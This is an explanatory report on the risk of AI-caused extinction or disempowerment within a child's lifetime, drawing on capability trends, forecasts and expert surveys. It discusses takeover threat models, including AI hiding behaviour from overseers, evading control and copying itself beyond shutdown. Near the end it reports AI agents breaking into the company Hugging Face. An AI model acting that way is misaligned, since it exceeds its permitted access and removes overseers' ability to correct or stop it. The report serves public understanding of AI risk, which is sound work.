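# Could AI Exterminate Humanity, or Do Worse, Within the Lifetime of a Child Born Today?

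## The question and its terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently harm it in some other way. The worry is nearly as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide. People now also worry about what AI could mean for children they have or might have. "If AI kills us all, will my children suffer?" wrote someone close to starting a family, in the online discussion *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* The same person wondered whether a parent would be at fault for having brought them into the world. In another thread, *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, the question was whether to have a baby at all when AI is moving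 this fast, and the worries included unemployment and international conflict as well as extinction.

Fault is a moral question that depends on the facts. The factual question to answer first is whether AI could kill a child born in December 2026, or leave her in a condition worse than death, before she would have died anyway.

### Three questions inside one

People who argue about this are often arguing about different things, because the question has three parts:

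1. When might there be AI capable of taking control of the world?
2. Would such an AI take control?
3. What would then happen to people?

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain effective control over the world against human wishes. Experts disagree about whether anything like it could end in extinction. As Bengio and colleagues describe the disagreement, some experts find extinction plausible, and those who don't have different reasons. Some argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, which is a view about when, if ever, AI could become capable of a takeover. Others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it gets far, which is a view about whether a capable AI would succeed in taking over.

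Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The AI must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. The abilities affect when loss of control could happen, while the tendency and opportunity together affect whether it does. These conditions don't determine what happens to people afterwards. An AI takeover and the death of everyone are separate events, though they are easy to conflate.

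Loss of control is also a broader idea than takeover. An AI that had copied itself onto servers around the world and that nobody could switch off would be out of control even if it governed nothing. In a slower, "passive" version, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any AI seizing it.

### Ability and goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions vary, however. Bengio and colleagues define AGI by cognitive tasks alone, so they would count a system that reasoned better than every lawyer and physicist but could not fix a pipe, while someone who takes "nearly all the work" strictly might not. Two forecasters who expect the same future can therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual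 task.

Neither definition fixes the point at which an AI could take control, and experts disagree about what combination of abilities that would require. Bengio and colleagues list several candidates, including hiding behaviour from overseers, planning and acting alone in complicated settings, and evading other people's attempts to regain control. An AI might have all of these abilities and still be very bad at quite a few human jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that control can fail without any AI that beats humans across the board, if people run a more limited system at large scale or connect it to important decisions. AGI could also arrive and humans could stay in charge of it for a long time. A predicted date for AGI is therefore only a rough guide to when an AI could take control, which is the date a parent cares about, and it could be too early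 or too late.

"AGI" and "superintelligence" describe an AI's abilities, while "misaligned" and "malevolent" describe its goals. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, which may or may not be harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless example, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

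Malevolent AI wants people to be harmed as an end in itself. It is a small subset of misaligned AI, since most of the unintended goals an AI might have don't involve hurting anyone. An AI built on purpose to hurt people would match its maker's intentions, so it counts as misaligned only by a broader standard that Bengio and colleagues also allow, the intentions of society as a whole. Words like "wants" and "pursues" don't imply an inner life here. A chess program pursues checkmate in that it picks the moves that lead there.

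A misaligned AI could kill as thoroughly as the malevolent kind usually shown in films. It could do so in the way a farmer kills young hares when he mows a meadow before the rain comes. The hares lie still in the long grass because that protects them from foxes, and the mower kills some of them. The farmer doesn't hate hares and may be rather fond of them, but he wants the hay they are lying in. They can do nothing about the mower, so their survival depends on whether he cares enough to walk the field first, which takes time he may not have.

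An AI with a large project of its own and no particular regard for people could be to them what the farmer is to the hares. The example shows only that something can be lethal without being hostile. It is not evidence that any AI will be that powerful or that careless. Nor does it show that such an AI would kill everyone, since the farmer leaves most of the hares in the county alive.

### What could happen to people

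Sienicki and Sienicki separate three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) from disasters that people recover from. A parent's question needs one more, because "or worse" is part of it. Roughly from least bad to worst:

1. A recoverable disaster. Many people die, possibly billions, but the survivors can rebuild and still run their own affairs. This may or may not end a given child's life. If it strikes young and old alike, her chance of dying in it is simply the share of people it kills.
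2. Irreversible collapse. Humans survive but lose for good the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Some children die in the collapse or in the hunger after it, and others grow up in what is left.
3. Permanent disempowerment. Humans survive but lose, for good, any real say over their future. This need not kill anyone. People could stay numerous, and even prosperous.
4. Extinction. No living human remains. If it comes in the child's lifetime it ends her life, along with everyone else's.
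5. Survival in conditions worse than death. The child's life goes on, and its going on is the harm. At the largest scale this becomes what researchers call an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened so far.

The order is debatable, since some people would rather die than be ruled by machines, even if the machines treated them well. The outcomes also need not follow one another. Extinction could happen without a prior collapse, and a society could be both collapsed and disempowered.

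Whether humanity goes extinct is a separate question from whether a child alive today dies early. A disaster that left a few million survivors would be far from extinction, but it would kill almost every child now alive. If people instead lost the ability to have children, humanity would eventually die out unless someone found a remedy, though everybody already born could still live to old age. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of reproduction from completed extinction, since getting from one to the other takes further assumptions about biology and technology.

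Permanence raises a similar difficulty. A society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later, so a claim that collapse or disempowerment is permanent always concerns events beyond any one person's lifetime. This hardly matters to the child herself, because a disempowerment that lasts ninety years is effectively permanent for her, even if her great-grandchildren undo it.

### How long the child's life would be

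A child born in December 2026 would turn 18 in December 2044 and be 24 at the end of 2050 and 73 at the start of 2100. Estimates of how much longer she would live, if AI changed nothing drastic, depend on which of two statistics one uses.

Period life expectancy is how long people would live on average if the death rates of a single year never changed. Under this measure, a child born today would have the same risk of dying at 80, in 2106 and 2107, as 80-year-olds have today. Cohort life expectancy uses the death rates that people born in the same year face at each age as they grow older. For a child born today, these include the rate for 30-year-olds around 2057 and the rate for 80-year-olds around 2107. Statisticians have to project these rates because nobody has observed them yet.

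The two methods give quite different answers. For babies born in the UK in 2024, the Office for National Statistics' *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) gives a period life expectancy of 83.3 years for girls and 79.4 for boys, and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2 and 86.9. The US figures are lower. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (2026), a US Social Security Administration note by Bye, Morgan and Morris, gives a cohort life expectancy of 84.4 years for both sexes together (86.6 for females, 82.3 for males) and a period life expectancy of 79.0. These figures are for a birth on 1 January 2027, which is close enough to December 2026.

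The cohort figure is the right one for a question about one child's whole life, because death rates change over time and the period figure assumes they don't. *Period and cohort life expectancy explained* (Office for National Statistics, 2023) shows that the period figure is around 8 to 10 years lower than the cohort figure for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000.

The average American child born in December 2026 can expect to live until about 2111. The average British boy born that month can expect to live until late 2113 and the average British girl until early 2117, and if anything those dates are slightly early, because they are based on figures for 2024 births. The Office for National Statistics expects 19.1% of the girls and 12.0% of the boys born in 2024 to reach 100, which a child born in December 2026 would do in December 2126.

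These projections depend on assumptions. The main one in the British tables is that death rates up to the age of 90 eventually fall by 1.1% a year. If they fall by 0.5% a year instead, life expectancy for a girl born in 2024 drops to 87.1 years, and at 1.9% it rises to 94.0 (for boys the range is 83.5 to 91.2). Because the tables assume smooth improvement, they don't account for a sudden cure for ageing or a catastrophe that kills everyone. The girl's life expectancy therefore serves as a baseline for roughly how much life she could lose in such a catastrophe.

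It also shows how much of her life a forecast covers. A forecast that stops in 2050 covers her childhood and her first few years as an adult. One that stops in 2100, a common end date for long-range forecasts, still leaves out the last eleven to seventeen years of an average life.

### What a probability needs

People who follow AI use "p(doom)" informally to mean a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The term has no fixed definition or time frame, so two people's figures may refer to different outcomes or periods.

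The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the period it covers. A healthy adult is very unlikely to die tomorrow but certain to die eventually. Similarly, someone can consistently give a low probability of AI catastrophe by 2030 and a much higher one by 2100. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a probability of extinction, whether short-run or long-run, is informative only if one knows the period and the assumptions behind it.

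An estimate of the probability of doom depends on which outcomes count as doom. If two people agree on how likely each outcome is, but one counts only extinction and the other also counts permanent disempowerment, the second person's estimate must be at least as high as the first's.

Then there are the conditions. A conditional risk is the probability of an outcome given that some earlier event has happened. "If a misaligned superintelligence takes over, everyone will probably die" is a claim of this kind, and a person can believe it while thinking that a child born today will very likely be fine, because she doubts that any such takeover will happen by 2117. To get from conditional claims to an overall risk, one multiplies along the chain of questions about when, whether and what then:

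P(extinction through takeover) = P(capable AI) × P(takeover | capable AI) × P(extinction | takeover)

The vertical bar means "given", and every event has to happen before the same end date. The multiplication doesn't assume that the steps are independent, as long as each factor is conditional on the step before it. An estimate can also depend on unstated assumptions. A forecaster who assumes that governments will do nothing is answering a different question from one who expects them to step in.

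Even done properly, this product covers only one route. People could use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe, or control could slip away gradually with no takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for such routes by splitting the total differently:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E is any of the permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the probability of avoiding all of these outcomes if C occurs. The last term includes slow disempowerment without a catastrophe, and anyone who leaves it out treats its probability as zero.

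Even this total is the wrong one for a parent, because it includes a future in which the child lives to 90, comfortable but powerless, and leaves out a disaster that kills her at seven but from which humanity could recover.

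## When advanced AI might arrive, judged from measured trends

The first factor in the chain, the probability that AI capable of a takeover exists by a given date, is the only one with years of measurements behind it. To get a date from them, a forecaster chooses a measure of what AI can do, fits a curve to its past growth, and finds the year in which the curve reaches a level that would count as advanced. The forecaster has to choose that level because the data, which constrain the curve, don't settle it.

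### A worked example

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the measure that forecasters most often extrapolate, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model would complete in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of the tasks. They then have the AI attempt each task six times and fit a curve for its chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

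The hours measure how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third.

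Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose AI counts as advanced once its horizon reaches one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow 167-fold, which takes about 7.4 doublings. In general:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

With a doubling every four months, 7.4 doublings take about 30 months and the date is July 2028. With a doubling every seven months they take about 52 months, and the date is May 2030. Other thresholds give other dates:

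| Threshold | Growth needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 14-fold | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year, 50% success | 167-fold | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years, 50% success | 1,670-fold | August 2029 | May 2032 |
| One working year, 80% success | 1,710-fold | September 2029 | May 2032 |

The last row starts from a much lower figure because it uses the 80% horizon, which was about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date about as much as making the task ten times longer. A plan to seize power might need to be more than 80% reliable, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

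A child born in December 2026 would be five months old at the earliest date in the table and five years old at the latest. Nobody knows which row, if any, marks the point at which AI could take control.

### How solid the measurements are

Both doubling times have some support. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up since 2024. In January, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At 89 days, the working-year date in the example would be November 2027.

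In that January analysis, the horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4 (2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its figures, and those for recent models are now somewhat lower.

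By then the models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure, because once a model can do nearly every task, the results can't show how much more it could do. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which included too few long ones. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

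*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. This matters for the longer thresholds because someone working alone for a year has to keep deciding what is worth doing next.

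In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the working-year date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one, much less than the choice of threshold does.

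Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 may come from models passing through the easier range. That can't explain all of it, because the growth from about one hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours in early 2026, a doubling every three to four months, all happened above that range.

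### A broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. It covers more than METR's tasks, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

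Getting a date from the index requires converting its points into another measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year. The index therefore supports the faster rate in the worked example, but it isn't fully independent evidence because the conversion rule comes from METR's measurements.

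### Letting the rate change

A straight extrapolation assumes a constant growth rate. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model in which the rate can change. One of the model's main quantities is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a training method that is twice as efficient counts as twice the computing power. The forecasters project the growth of computing power and of the human research workforce. In the original version of the model, they used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute a particular milestone needs. As AI takes over more of the research, algorithms improve faster, which brings later milestones forward.

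The first big milestone is the automated coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a lower bar than AGI because it concerns one kind of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought the milestone was as likely as not to be reached by mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median by a similar amount.

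By November Kokotajlo was expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster until there is superintelligence. The group's forecasts have also moved later. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top human experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, after corrections to the model and new results from it. A forecast that can move four years in seven months and then start moving back raises the question of how wide a range of dates the forecaster considers plausible.

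The AI Futures Project forecasts have a long tail of late dates, partly because the forecasters expect growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time. If the automated coder doesn't come soon, it may therefore come much later. Superintelligence requires further steps after that, each with its own uncertainty. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, whose own dates are early, puts the probability of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

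### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI is already making AI research faster, all of these dates could be too late. Anthropic has set a threshold for when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, and it invited METR to look into the claim.

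METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated the company was, by October, improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, and three unreleased models helped raise it to 1.9.

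The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI but says this estimate is very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

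There are other possible explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic spent much of this period catching up with the leading companies, which is presumably easier than leading. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

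In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these estimates little weight, and in May it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). Even accurate estimates of individual productivity wouldn't show how much faster the company as a whole works, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

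The acceleration could continue or stall. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The extra labour may add little to the total effort, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Davidson thinks a doubling of pace without a shortage of computing power rules out theories in which a shortage slows progress early, but one could still slow it later. He therefore moved his dates much earlier but became only moderately more confident of an intelligence explosion. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident of that.

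If horizons in the worked example doubled every two months from December 2026 instead of every four, they would reach one working year around October 2027 rather than July 2028.

### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are easier for AI than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark, and the human completion times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows it. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels.

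OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents succeed at research tasks that the company's staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

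Naam takes these data as evidence that the famous charts are misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible assignments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the index gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR used newcomers to time its tasks, which might account for a factor of ten, but a factor of three or four would remain unexplained.

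Even so, exponential growth makes up for a low starting point fairly quickly. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach one working year in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, and in spring 2034 if it doubled every seven. Those dates are between one and two years later than in the table. Slower growth would cause a longer delay than a lower starting point, and Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

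OpenAI's figures suggest that the length of task agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they can complete reliably. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Whether occasional or reliable success matters more for danger depends partly on whether an AI could fail unnoticed and try again.

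A longer horizon in any case shows only greater ability, not the tendency or the opportunity to use it against people.

### What could push the dates back

METR fits an exponential curve because it matches the data far better than a straight line does. The most important alternative is an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. Measurements from the rising part can't show where the curve will level off, so a good fit so far is weak evidence about 2030.

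*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that AI progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It links the recent fast growth to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. While reinforcement learning used a small share of the computing budget, companies could multiply that share many times over at little cost, but once the share is large, spending on it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. METR's findings at Anthropic don't fit that prediction well so far, but there is still a year for it to come true.

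Bengio and colleagues considered a plateau, steady growth and dramatic acceleration all plausible between early 2026 and 2030. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check its methods against. They recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, even though dates have moved earlier across several methods. Models of computing power give dates in the 2030s, while a large expert survey gives 2047.

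People can also slow the trend on purpose. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, it announced a broader pause until it had more safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

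These pauses did not stop research. Anthropic completed training runs for three internal models between July and October, and the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI agents rose 62% from September to October. A single pause also delays any milestone by at most its own length, and by less if companies keep building data centres and working on algorithms during it. A lasting agreement would cause a longer delay. If horizons doubled every eight months from December 2026 instead of every four, the working-year date would move from July 2028 to March 2030.

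## What surveys, forecasting panels and researchers estimate

Measured trends give some evidence about when AI might be able to take control. Nobody has comparable measurements of whether it would, or of what would happen to people afterwards, so researchers have mostly asked informed people what they expect. The answers about timing range from "AGI already exists" to the end of the century, and the answers about risk range from 0% to 100%. They vary this much partly because people disagree and partly because they were asked different questions.

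### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run nearly the same large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

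For one question with no end date, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 26% of researchers put the risk at 25% or more.

The median doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the answers were 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%.

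The 2023 edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 saw this version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the median hardly represents a shared view. In a separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 researchers gave a median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" result of human-level AI, with extinction as the example. That question didn't mention disempowerment, which may partly explain the lower figure.

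AI Impacts also asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest one. A child born in December 2026 would be 15 for most of 2042. But when AI Impacts asked what year every occupation could be automated, researchers answered 2098, when she would be 71.

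Those two dates ought to be close together, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. The gap is larger than the difference between any two groups of experts below, so anyone who quotes a date from this survey should also quote the question. Forecasts can also move later over time. Researchers from the 2016 survey who were contacted again for the 2019 survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

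About half of respondents put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, but only 34% wanted AI progress over the next five years to be slower than it was at the time, and the same share wanted it to be faster. Some may think that slowing down wouldn't help, or that the benefits are worth the risk. Others may not believe their own estimates. More respondents were substantially or extremely worried about AI making it easier to spread false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

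### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions, most of them about events within a few years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked panelists about an AI catastrophe that kills, within a five-year period, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period.

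The forecasters answered for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people but might leave more than seven billion alive, so it is not the same as extinction. If everyone faced the same risk, a 10% chance of this catastrophe would mean roughly a 1% chance of death for a given child if it killed 800 million people, and a 10% chance if it killed everybody.

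To combine the two rows into one forecast, you would need to know how likely rapid progress is. LEAP asked experts how its panellists would vote in 2030 on which scenario the world most resembled, and the average expert expected 23% of them to choose the rapid one. That figure isn't the probability of rapid progress, because someone could expect 23% of the votes to go that way and still be almost sure that progress won't be rapid. The institute originally presented it as a plain probability and changed the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

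In the rapid world, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI alone. When each expert's estimate for AI is divided by their estimate for all causes, the median share is about two-thirds in the rapid world and 30% in the slow one. Some forecasters thought AI would be involved in so much that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the familiar dangers were substantial risks even without AI.

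Panellists generally thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panellists disagreed about the larger catastrophe partly because they disagreed about what would happen after such an event. Some expected it to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

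LEAP's AGI dates come from an earlier wave in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. That forecast is cautious compared with the trends, since even the slower rate in the worked example reaches eight hours in autumn 2027. They also expected AGI about 20 years after that milestone, so they evidently don't think skill at long software tasks is close to general ability.

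In LEAP's predecessor, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the risk roughly ten times lower than experts did. Participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding the top 5%, the bottom 5% and seven people who answered exactly zero. Superforecasters aren't sceptical about everything to do with AI, as their earlier AGI date in 2026 shows.

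Good forecasters can underestimate how quickly AI will improve. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, had predicted in 2021. But that forecast was about ability, and people who misjudge how soon AI will do mathematics may still be right about whether it will kill people.

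### Smaller and more selective groups

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2033, when a child born in December 2026 would be six. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between year and risk was weak (−0.25).

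In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, while other respondents called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

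For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how much harm AI would do over five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% without further safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a computer failure costing that much would count even if it hurt nobody.

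Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 authors of AI papers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. AGI here meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much easier definition to meet than LEAP's. Thirty percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

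The highest figures come from a survey of 89 people who attended a lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made his case, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him. The two then published the survey, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range after it.

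| Source | Who answered, and when | Outcome and end date | Probability | Even chance of advanced AI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 296 AI researchers, 2019 | "Extremely bad" result of human-level AI, no end date | Median 2% | 2060 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Experts roughly ten times as high as superforecasters | – |
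| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2047 |
| Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 2042 (every task), 2098 (every occupation) |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | 59 leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | 2033 |
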